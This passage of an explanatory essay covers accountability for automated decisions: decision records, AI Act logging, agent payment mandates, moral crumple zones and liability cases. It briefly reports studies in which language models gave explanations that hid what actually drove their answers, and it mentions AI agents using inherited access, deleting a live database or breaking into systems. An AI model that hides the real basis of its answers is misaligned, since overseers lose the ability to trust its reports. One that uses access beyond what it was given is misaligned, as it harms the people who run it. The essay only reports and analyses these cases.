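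Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

One reply is that catching mistakes is only part of a reviewer's job. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify several other roles for people in automated systems, such as giving reasons, treating the person affected with dignity and slowing a process that moves too fast. An applicant may value an explanation from someone who listened, even if the decision stays the same. But this is a weak defence of a reviewer who clicks through applications without speaking to anyone. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify what the person is there to do.

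Others accept that oversight often fails but think the conditions for success are known well enough to be useful. Sterz and colleagues (2024) propose four: the overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to do the job and the right intentions. California's requirements cover the first two fairly well. None of the laws can guarantee the other two, although an employer can help by giving overseers enough time and not rewarding them for speed.

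The experiments described earlier support much of Green's first criticism, but their results varied too widely to show that oversight is useless. They also support Green's demand for evidence about each system, since no general judgment about oversight would be right in every case.

Green's point about legitimacy is strongest where involving a person removes other protections. In California, a lender with a qualifying reviewer doesn't have to give notice, explain the technology or offer an opt-out under these rules. A reviewer who meets the requirements but misses most errors can therefore leave applicants worse off than if the lender had admitted that the decision was automated. The criticism is weaker against the AI Act, which requires suppliers of high-risk systems to test their accuracy and manage their risks as well as provide for human oversight.

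Democratic approval would be hard to apply to a private lender and slow for agencies that use many small programs. The demand for evidence is easier to adopt. Before relying on a reviewer as a safeguard, a lender could test the reviewer on past applications with planted errors and count how many good recommendations the reviewer reversed.

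## What should a decision record contain?

Several of these laws depend on what a reviewer knew, read and had the power to change. A company can prove this only if it keeps a *decision record*, a stored account of what a system produced, what happened next and on whose authority.

When software advises, a person makes the choice, so the record should show what the person saw and when, what they decided, and their reason if they departed from the advice. When software acts, nobody may have looked at the case. The human choices came earlier, when someone set the threshold and someone allowed the software to act. The record should therefore show the authority for the action, the threshold and software version in force, the action and its effect, and any chance to stop or undo it.

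### One payment, two records

Suppose a thief in Lisbon steals a tourist's card and phone and spends 240 at an online electronics shop. The fraud model scores the payment 0.92. One bank's software flags the payment for an analyst, who lets it through. Another bank's software blocks it and texts the tourist, but the thief replies from the stolen phone and the software lifts the block. In both cases, the tourist disputes the payment.

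The advisory bank's record might look like this. A real record would give a name beside each job title.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Payment | 240 to an online electronics shop, requested at 14:02:05 |
| Advice | Stop the payment; score 0.92 from model version 7.3 |
| What the analyst saw | The score, the warnings "new device" and "unusual shop", and a note that the customer was travelling in Portugal |
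| When | Opened at 14:06:10, decided at 14:06:52 |
| Default outcome | Payment goes through at 14:30 |
| Decision | Let it through |
| Reason for departing from the advice | "Customer is in Portugal" |
| Who set the threshold | Fraud policy manager: flag at 0.90 or above, since 4 May |
| Who approved the deployment | Head of fraud prevention |
| Who reviewed the case | Fraud analyst |
| Who owns the outcome | Head of card payments |

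The acting bank needs different fields for the same payment.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Payment | 240 to an online electronics shop, requested at 14:02:05 |
| Score and version | 0.92 from model version 7.3, with a stored copy of the inputs |
| Authority | Card policy 12: the software may block payments up to 5,000 without approval and lift a block if the customer confirms |
| Threshold in force | Block at 0.90 or above, since 4 May |
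| Action | Blocked at 14:02:07 |
| Effect | Shop received a refusal; customer received a text |
| Chance to stop or undo | Customer could confirm by text for 30 minutes; an analyst could lift the block or make it permanent |
| What followed | "Yes" from the registered phone at 14:03:20; block lifted; shop took the payment at 14:04:01 |
| Who set the threshold | Fraud policy manager |
| Who approved the deployment | Head of fraud prevention |
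| Who reviewed the case | Nobody |
| Who owns the outcome | Head of card payments |

The *outcome owner*, in the last row of each table, is the person or organisation that must answer for the result of a decision.

The two banks lost the same amount for different reasons. The advisory bank can check whether the travel note justified the analyst's decision. If the note cuts the odds of fraud tenfold, as in the earlier example, the probability of fraud falls from 0.92 to about 0.53. With the costs used earlier, letting the payment through would then cost 128 on average and stopping it would cost 28, so the analyst gave the note too much weight.

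At the bank whose software acts on payments itself, the software was right to block the payment. The weakness was the rule that lets a text from the registered phone lift a block, so the bank should look at who approved that rule. Recording the analyst on duty as the reviewer would be misleading, because that analyst never saw the payment.

### Records of the whole process

Both tables describe one decision, but the cause of a bad decision may lie months earlier. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) treat automated decision-making as a process with organisational as well as technical steps, from commissioning a system and building the model to making decisions and investigating them. For each stage, they consider what records would let an outsider review both a single decision and the whole process. They call this *reviewability*.

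The bank's commissioning records would include its reasons for letting software block payments without approval. The model-building records would describe the training data and might show that nobody had corrected the scores for the higher share of fraud in that data, the problem described earlier. Neither sample record would reveal this mistake, though each could link to the training records for model 7.3.

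An explanation of the model's output can't replace these records. In an earlier paper with the same title, Cobbe and Singh (2020) argue that explanations focus on the model and omit much of the process around it. A reader might learn from a correct explanation that an unusual shop raised the score, but not that the bank had never tested what happens when a thief has the customer's phone.

Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019) propose *decision provenance* for decisions that pass through several systems or organisations. It involves tracking how data moves between them and what each one does with it. In a case like SCHUFA's, the scoring company's records would show how it calculated the score, and the lender's would show how it used the score. An investigator could connect the two only if both companies stored the same reference number for the application.

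These proposals for what to record are not evidence that organisations with better records make better decisions. The right records depend on who will review the process and why, so Cobbe and colleagues don't recommend recording everything.

### Logs under the AI Act

Under the AI Act's logging rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. VDE, a German technology association, lists three purposes for the logs: detecting risks and major changes to the system, helping the supplier monitor it after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

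For most high-risk systems, the Act doesn't list the fields a log must contain. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24970 is meant to give more concrete guidance, according to aai-institute's *Record keeping*.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces from a street camera with a watchlist. Under the text of Article 12(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the log must at least contain:

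- when each use of the system started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The log refers to people in the plural because, under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate.

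The word "separately" is important. Suppose each person accepts one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, they will both accept only one in 100. If the second person sees the first answer and always agrees with it, the pair will accept one in ten, the same as one person alone. If the log contains only the two names, a reader can't tell which case occurred. The log should also show when each person answered and whether they could see the other's answer.

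The minimum log also leaves out images that produced no match. This protects the privacy of people who just walked past the camera, but it prevents anyone from using the log to count how often the system missed someone on the watchlist.

*Record-Keeping*, a set of draft compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP, points out that organisations using high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That can be too short for a dispute. EU payment law, for example, gives customers up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. The bank's fraud model isn't on the Act's high-risk list for credit, but if the bank kept its logs for only six months, it might have no record left when a customer complained in the tenth month.

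Ordinary software logs may also miss the most important facts about oversight. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs mostly record inputs, outputs, times, software versions and errors. Many serious failures instead involve unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out. A log could correctly record a credit score and the time of a refusal without showing whether the reviewer opened the applicant's file.

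### Who was driving?

Many ordinary cars have an event data recorder, which stores technical data from around the time of a crash. An automated car also needs to record whether the driver or the software was in control. A separate recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), does this. Law Insider's *Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) definition* says the recorder should make clear "who was requested to drive" and "who was actually driving".

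During a handover, the person or system in control can differ for several seconds from the one that has been signaled to take over. Suppose a car signals the driver to take over at 14:00:00 and the driver takes the wheel at 14:00:08. If the car crashes at 14:00:05, the software is still driving, although it has already signaled the driver to take over. If the car crashes at 14:00:09, the driver has been in control for only one second.

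According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the recorder should record when automated driving starts or stops, when the car leaves the conditions the software can handle, and when a fallback response begins. A collision should also trigger a more detailed recording of the car's movements and sensor data. Another UN document, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, says investigators should be able to retrieve the data through a publicly documented interface. The car's display should show the driver when the automated driving feature was activated and deactivated, subject to data protection limits on the exact times.

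Doherty (2021) quotes a UN framework that describes recording the status of both the system and the driver to help establish the cause of a crash. The UN working party on automated vehicles later agreed that the data could also be useful for liability, but that this was not the primary goal, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs. Separating cause from liability is sensible, because a driver who had control for one second may have had no chance to avoid the crash. The data can show the order of events, but an investigator still has to judge whether the handover was reasonable.

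### Signed mandates for AI agents that buy things

A shop usually assumes that a person clicked "buy". If an AI agent placed the order, the shop and the bank may need proof that the user authorised it. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide this proof.

AP2 uses *mandates*, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. Changing a mandate after it is signed invalidates the signature. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two types. A checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy particular goods. A payment mandate shows that the agent may pay for that purchase, and it goes to the company that supplies the payment details and sometimes to the card network.

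| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The final basket and payment | Conditions, such as two tickets for no more than $1,000 |
| Who signs for the final purchase | The user | The agent, using a key that the user's mandate names |
| What the shop and payment companies check | The user's signature and the purchase details | The signatures, and whether the purchase meets the conditions |

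Under the default-outcome test, the agent counts as advising on the purchase when the user is present, because it can't buy anything until the user approves, and as acting when the user is absent.

When the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the shop signs a statement of the goods and the price. The agent then sends the details to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code instead of a language model. The user checks and approves the purchase there. A *hash* links each mandate to the shop's signed statement. It is a short code calculated from the statement's contents, so it would no longer match if the agent later substituted a more expensive ticket.

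Before the agent can buy something in the user's absence, it has to repeat back what it thinks the user wants, and the user has to confirm it, for example with a fingerprint. The user's signed conditions form an "open" mandate. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, such as tickets, it signs a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase and sends both mandates. Code at the shop and the payment companies checks the purchase against the conditions. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a shop that is unsure whether it can meet the user's request can require the user to come back and confirm.

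The agent may not reuse an open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous purchase. Otherwise it could buy the tickets from two shops, with a valid mandate at each.

#### What the signature proves

A signed mandate is good evidence of what the user approved, but not necessarily of what they wanted. The agent writes the mandate from its interpretation of the user's request, and AP2 doesn't specify how it should interpret requests. If a user asks for seats "close to the stage", the agent might write "rows 1 to 20". A user who skims the screen and approves has authorised row 19, even if they wanted to sit closer.

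The evidence is also spread among several companies. The agent and the shop may hold the checkout mandate, while the agent and the payment companies may hold the payment mandate. Investigators can match the two mandates by their shared hash, but AP2 leaves open how long each company must keep its part of the evidence, how investigators can obtain it and how to resolve disputes.

Individual mandates also work badly for a budget that covers several purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend up to $300 a month on groceries. After purchases of $70, $90 and $100, it has $40 left, so a fourth purchase of $60 would exceed the budget, even though the shop has done nothing wrong and may not know about the other three. In September 2026, EMVCo (2026), the technical body for card payment standards, published a draft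 framework for a shared service that would let the companies involved look up and update what a customer has authorised.

#### How widely shops use it

In April 2026, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops open standards for signing in. The alliance is using AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a related system from Mastercard and Google, to develop standards for agent payments (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* describes Verifiable Intent as a tamper-proof log of agent actions that the user authorised.

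The consultancy Flagship Advisory Partners (2026) found in August that only 4 of 80 large US and European companies supported checkout by an agent. Salesforce, one of the four, supports both AP2 and OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP).

Agents buy from other shops by using the website as a person would. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which reports data from the fraud-prevention company's own network of shops, found that 80 per cent of agents' orders in the week of 23 November went through ordinary web pages and the rest through ACP or Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). The web-page share had been 15 per cent in early September, before Meta launched its Muse agent, which uses ordinary web pages.

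Forter doesn't give a separate figure for AP2. Google designed AP2 to work with UCP, but Google's agent placed only 2 per cent of agents' orders that week. Shops therefore probably don't receive a signed mandate for most agent purchases. Agents' total orders rose about sixteenfold between early September and late November, so orders through the two commerce protocols may still have grown several times over.

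Customers may also be reluctant to let an agent authorise payments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37 per cent would let it authorise a payment.

### A name doesn't show control

The advisory bank's record names an analyst who spent 42 seconds on the case. It doesn't show whether the analyst could have taken longer, had permission to phone the customer, or had 200 other flags waiting. Naming the fraud policy manager may be of little use if the manager only accepted the supplier's default threshold. An outcome owner who can't change the threshold or switch the software off has little control over the outcome.

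Alongside each name, a bank can record evidence of how much control that person had. For the analyst, this could be the length of the queue and the actions available on the screen. For the manager, it could be the alternatives they considered before choosing 0.90. For the outcome owner, it could be the last time they changed or suspended the system.

A log can attribute an action to someone who played no part in it. When Amazon's agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access, a log that recorded only the account would have attributed the agent's changes to the engineer. The log needs separate fields for the account, the agent that used it and the person who assigned the task.

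### Stated reasons may not be causes

The warnings "new device" and "unusual shop" may not be what raised the score to 0.92. If the bank stores the inputs and the model version, it can change one input at a time and recalculate the score. If the score is 0.91 with a familiar device and 0.40 with a familiar shop, the shop mattered much more than the device. This test can miss causes that work only in combination, but it is better evidence than the list of warnings.

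Language models can write convincing reasons that leave out what influenced their answers. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the right answer was always "A". This pushed the models towards "A" on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time. Newer models' explanations may be more complete, but the record should still label an AI agent's explanation as a statement by the model and store it separately from the commands the agent ran and the files it opened.

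The analyst's stated reason needs similar caution, because pilots in the flight simulator experiments described earlier remembered cues that had never appeared. A copy of the analyst's screen is therefore better evidence of what they saw than an explanation they write a month later.

### Privacy and surveillance

A detailed record can reveal where a customer was, what they bought and when they were away from home. It can also show how long an analyst spent on each case, which an employer might use to push for faster reviews. Analysts who know this may write reasons to protect themselves rather than to help an investigator.

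The UN regulation on ordinary crash recorders, published on EUR-Lex, avoids some of these risks by leaving out the car's identification number and location, information about the driver, and the date and time. Engineers can still use the data to study crashes and design safer cars. But the recorder in an automated car has to store times, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the driver took control before or after the crash.

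AP2 limits the data differently, by having the agent show each company only the conditions it needs to check. A shop therefore needn't learn about limits that have nothing to do with its sale. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* likewise says companies can check transaction details in a dispute without exposing them more widely.

A bank could keep only the score, model version, threshold and outcome for payments that pass without a flag. That is enough to find which frauds the model missed, but not to test why it missed them. For flagged and blocked payments, it could keep the full record until the 13-month period for reporting them ends, then delete the details of undisputed payments. It could let investigators see an analyst's screen history only when they open a case, and exclude that history from the figures managers use to judge analysts' speed.

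## Who answers for a bad outcome?

A decision record can show that a manager set a threshold and that no analyst saw a payment. It doesn't settle who should answer for the loss, partly because "answering for" an outcome can mean four things. In the earlier example, a bank's software correctly blocked a thief's payment, then lifted the block after the thief replied from the tourist's stolen phone.

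| Relation to the outcome | Who has it here |
|---|---|
| Causing it | The thief, and the software that lifted the block |
| Having authority over it | Whoever approved the rule that a text can lift a block |
| Having to explain it | The head of card payments |
| Having to pay for it | The bank, since EU law usually makes banks refund unauthorised payments |

The bank has to pay even if all its staff did their jobs well. At another bank, a call-centre worker might have to explain a rule they had no say in.

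### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and ran it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and a valve opened to relieve pressure but then jammed open, letting cooling water drain away. The backup supply failed too, because someone had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier.

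The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generators. They relied on the level in a different tank, which stayed full, and concluded there was too much water. They then switched off the backup pumps that the automation had started, and over a third of the core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but concluded that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe and told workers to cut corners when testing valves, and the designers had given the operators misleading instruments. The operators helped cause the meltdown but had little authority over the conditions that led to their mistake.

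Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also found that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had supervised its safety drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, although the company had more control over the system than the driver did. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

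Sometimes the law makes the operator responsible in advance. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out that US rules hold pilots legally responsible for an aircraft even while software is flying it.

### The responsibility gap

If a machine learns from experience, its maker can't fully predict what it will do and its user can't fully control it. Blaming either seems unfair, so nobody may be responsible for a bad outcome. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the *responsibility gap*.

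*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) raises a similar worry about AI agents and gives three causes. Many people each control only part of what leads to the harm, agents act faster than anyone can intervene, and the law was designed for decisions that people make one at a time. But the paper rejects the excuse that an "autonomous" agent did it. If an agent deletes a live database, someone trained it, someone gave it access and someone approved its use.

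This is a good answer to anyone who claims that no human choice was involved. But it doesn't show that any of these people was at fault, since each choice may have been reasonable at the time. The victim can still receive compensation if the law makes someone pay regardless of fault.

### Insurance denials and the doctor's signature

Patients in the US are suing several health insurers over software that helped deny their claims. In the two best-known cases, the insurers say clinicians made the decisions and the software was only advisory, while the patients say the software effectively made them.

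UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how many days of care a patient will need, for example in a nursing facility after an injury. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke a leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

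The lawsuit alleges that patients who appealed against such denials won about 90 per cent of the time, but that only about 0.2 per cent appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, so appeals would correct very few mistakes. The share of all denials that were wrong could be lower than 90 per cent, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

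Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, also reports that the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the number of days the software predicted, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is about five hours. Even if the target applied only to averages, staff who extended one patient's stay would have to shorten others to meet it. Reviewers in that position have little freedom to use their formal authority to disagree with the software.

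The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed the patients to sue for breach of contract. UnitedHealth had told its members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their claims, so the case depends on whether they did. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), UnitedHealth calls the claim that nH Predict makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise", a dispute the court left for later.

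The same order made UnitedHealth hand over documents on whether it had designed nH Predict to replace doctors' judgement, how it assessed the staff who used it and what its AI review board did. The company didn't have to disclose the source code. For this claim, evidence about how UnitedHealth treated the staff who used the model matters more than evidence about how the model works.

No court has yet ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts, and UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026) denies any liability. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September told both sides to propose new deadlines,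 so those dates may change.

#### Cigna's batch reviews

Cigna's PxDx software checks whether Cigna covers the procedure on a claim for the diagnosis listed. If not, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, who can approve the denial. According to a ProPublica investigation cited by the insurance broker NFP, Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests this way in two months of 2022, and its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

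Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, and Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company argues that its doctors could work quickly because they relied on coverage policies based on medical evidence. If a policy clearly excludes a test for a diagnosis, reading the patient's whole file might not change the answer. That argument would justify having the software apply the rule openly, but the patients say Cigna had promised them a doctor's decision.

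In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the patients' case against Cigna continue. According to Courthouse News, he thought that having a medical director who only "pushes the button" conflicts with the plain language of the health plan. He ruled before any trial, when a judge has to assume that the patients' factual claims are true. He dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the terms that entitled them to payment. The patients may therefore be able to prove that Cigna made its decisions improperly without proving that it should have paid for their treatment.

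Cigna has since produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the August *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the patients to ask to sue as a class. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

A doctor's signature wasn't enough to get either case dismissed. But both sets of patients relied on a promise or rule that clinicians would decide, so an insurer that had openly promised only an automated decision might be harder to sue. Neither case is an example of a moral crumple zone, because the patients sued the companies and not the doctors who signed. The companies would clearly have to pay if the patients won. But three years after the suit began, Lokken's family still doesn't know whether UnitedHealth owes them anything.

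### A chatbot and a car

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal had to decide who answered for a chatbot's mistake. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel.

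Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt, a customer. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part less than another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

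The chatbot only advised under the default-outcome test, since Moffatt decided to buy the ticket. But no employee checked the chatbot's answer before Moffatt saw it, so the airline could not blame anyone else. The ruling in Moffatt v. Air Canada came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts.

*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) involved software that acted under a person's supervision. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up a phone he had dropped. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 100 km/h and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

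Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's automatic speed control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

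Tesla's appeal was still before a federal court in July 2026. According to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would cut the punitive damages to about $129 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. Counting the full compensation, which is itself $129 million, would raise the limit to $387 million and leave the punitive damages unchanged. A Florida bill to restrict carmakers' liability for driver-assistance systems stalled in committee in March.

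McGee wasn't a moral crumple zone, because watching the road would probably have prevented the crash. The verdict also shows that a maker can be liable even when the driver was careless. But dividing fault can leave victims without full compensation. McGee's share of the losses was about $86 million, which very few drivers could pay, and Florida law doesn't generally make one defendant cover another's share.

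### Agreeing on responsibility in advance

The jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash. Some newer arrangements settle who is responsible before anyone is hurt.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every self-driving car must have a company that answers for how it drives, usually its maker or the developer of its software. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but they still have to make sure the car is insured and children wear seat belts. If the car signals them to take over, they lose this immunity when the time allowed for the handover runs out. Someone who reacts too slowly could then be blamed, so the protection depends on whether the time limit is realistic.

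Under an earlier Act, from 2018, the insurer pays anyone injured by a car that was driving itself, so the injured person doesn't have to wait while companies argue about software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker or whoever else was at fault. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Drivers remain responsible for cars like McGee's, which need constant supervision, but the 2024 Act makes it an offence to market those cars in a way that suggests they drive themselves.

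The US company Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for wrong results from its eye-screening software if clinics use it as directed. In 2018, the FDA allowed the software to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking the photographs. In the trial that supported its approval, the software identified about 87 per cent of patients with the disease, so it would miss roughly 130 of every 1,000 patients who have it. A maker can estimate that risk and insure against it, while a family doctor who can't interpret the photographs can't catch the errors. In 2019, the American Medical Association adopted the similar position that developers of autonomous medical AI are best placed to manage this liability and should accept it.

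In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor's approval. The trial excludes controlled drugs such as strong painkillers. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the software's decisions, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If 1 per cent of renewals were dangerous, the chance of at least one among the 250 would be about 92 per cent, but at a rate of 0.1 per cent it would be only about 22 per cent. The reviews should therefore reveal common faults, but patients harmed by rare ones would have to rely on the insurance.

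### Software as a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, whether the software runs on a device or online, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can also be liable for defects caused by a later update or by its failure to supply a security update.

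| What happens because of a defect | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| An automated pump injures its wearer with too much insulin | Yes |
| An AI agent destroys a user's family photos | Yes, if they suffer a loss as a result |
| An AI agent destroys data that a company uses only for its business | No |
| A lender's software wrongly refuses a loan | No, because the loss is purely financial |
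| A chatbot gives a customer the wrong fare rules | No, for the same reason |

The directive covers both software that advises and software that acts. If a doctor follows a dangerous recommendation from defective software, the doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient. But the directive doesn't treat information by itself as a product, so courts will have to decide when a chatbot's harmful answer is a software defect rather than just bad information.

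Proving a defect in complex software could be very hard, so the directive lets a court order a company to disclose evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The directive leaves out most organisations that only use software. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue anyone whose fault led an AI system to cause harm, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that incidents with AI agents have revived calls for such a law. Some of these incidents happened during testing, and the new directive may not help in such cases because the developer hasn't yet put the model on the market.

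Members of the US Congress have proposed laws that focus on developers. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. For example, if an agent broke into another company's systems during a task, the developer could not avoid liability just because nobody intended the break-in. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months. According to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), a separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

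### Who can prevent the harm?

One reason to make someone pay for harm is to give them a financial reason to prevent it. Suppose a developer sells diagnostic software to 100 hospitals, and its mistakes do 20,000 of harm a year at each, or 2 million in total. The developer could halve the harm by spending 400,000 a year on better testing. Each hospital could halve whatever harm remains by spending 4,000 a year on careful reviews. If they all did so, the harm would fall to 500,000 and the precautions would cost 800,000, for the lowest possible total of 1.3 million.

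| Who pays for the harm | Who takes precautions | Harm plus precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals pay for everything | Hospitals only | 1.4 million |
| The developer pays for everything | Developer only | 1.4 million |
| Each side pays half | One side only | 1.4 million |
| The developer pays, except where a hospital skipped the reviews | Both | 1.3 million |

An equal split fails because each side would pay the full cost of its precaution but get only half the benefit. The last rule works because a hospital that skips its reviews pays for all the harm that occurs there, while the developer pays for any harm that occurs despite a hospital's reviews. Digital Diagnostics' promise is similar because it covers only clinics that use the software as directed. The example assumes that hospitals can't tell how well the developer tests its software. If they could, they might pay more for a safer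 version, and the choice of rule would matter less.

The last rule also depends on effective reviews. Suppose they catch only a tenth of the harm that remains after the developer's testing, which is plausible given how poorly people sometimes check software. A review programme would then prevent 1,000 of harm at each hospital but cost 4,000. Hospitals would still pay for it to avoid liability, and the doctors who signed would become "moral crumple zones", blamed for errors they were unlikely to catch. Before blaming someone for missing a mistake, a court should therefore consider whether a careful person in the same job would usually have caught it.

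For AI agents, how responsibility is divided between the developer and the customer deploying the agent depends on what went wrong. A developer can train a model to stay within its limits, but usually can't see that a customer has given it an engineer's full access to live systems. The customer can restrict that access but can't retrain the model. This favours holding the developer liable when an agent breaks a clear limit, and the customer liable when the agent uses access it should never have had. If the customer has retrained an openly available model, they should bear more of the responsibility.

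A victim often can't tell which of these happened. Moffatt dealt with Air Canada and had no reason to know who had built its chatbot. Strict liability for the deployer gives the victim someone to claim from, and the deployer can then recover the money from the developer if the software was at fault, much as a British insurer can. This works only if the deployer can get the money back. A small clinic whose contract rules out any claim against its software supplier would have to pay for mistakes it couldn't have prevented.
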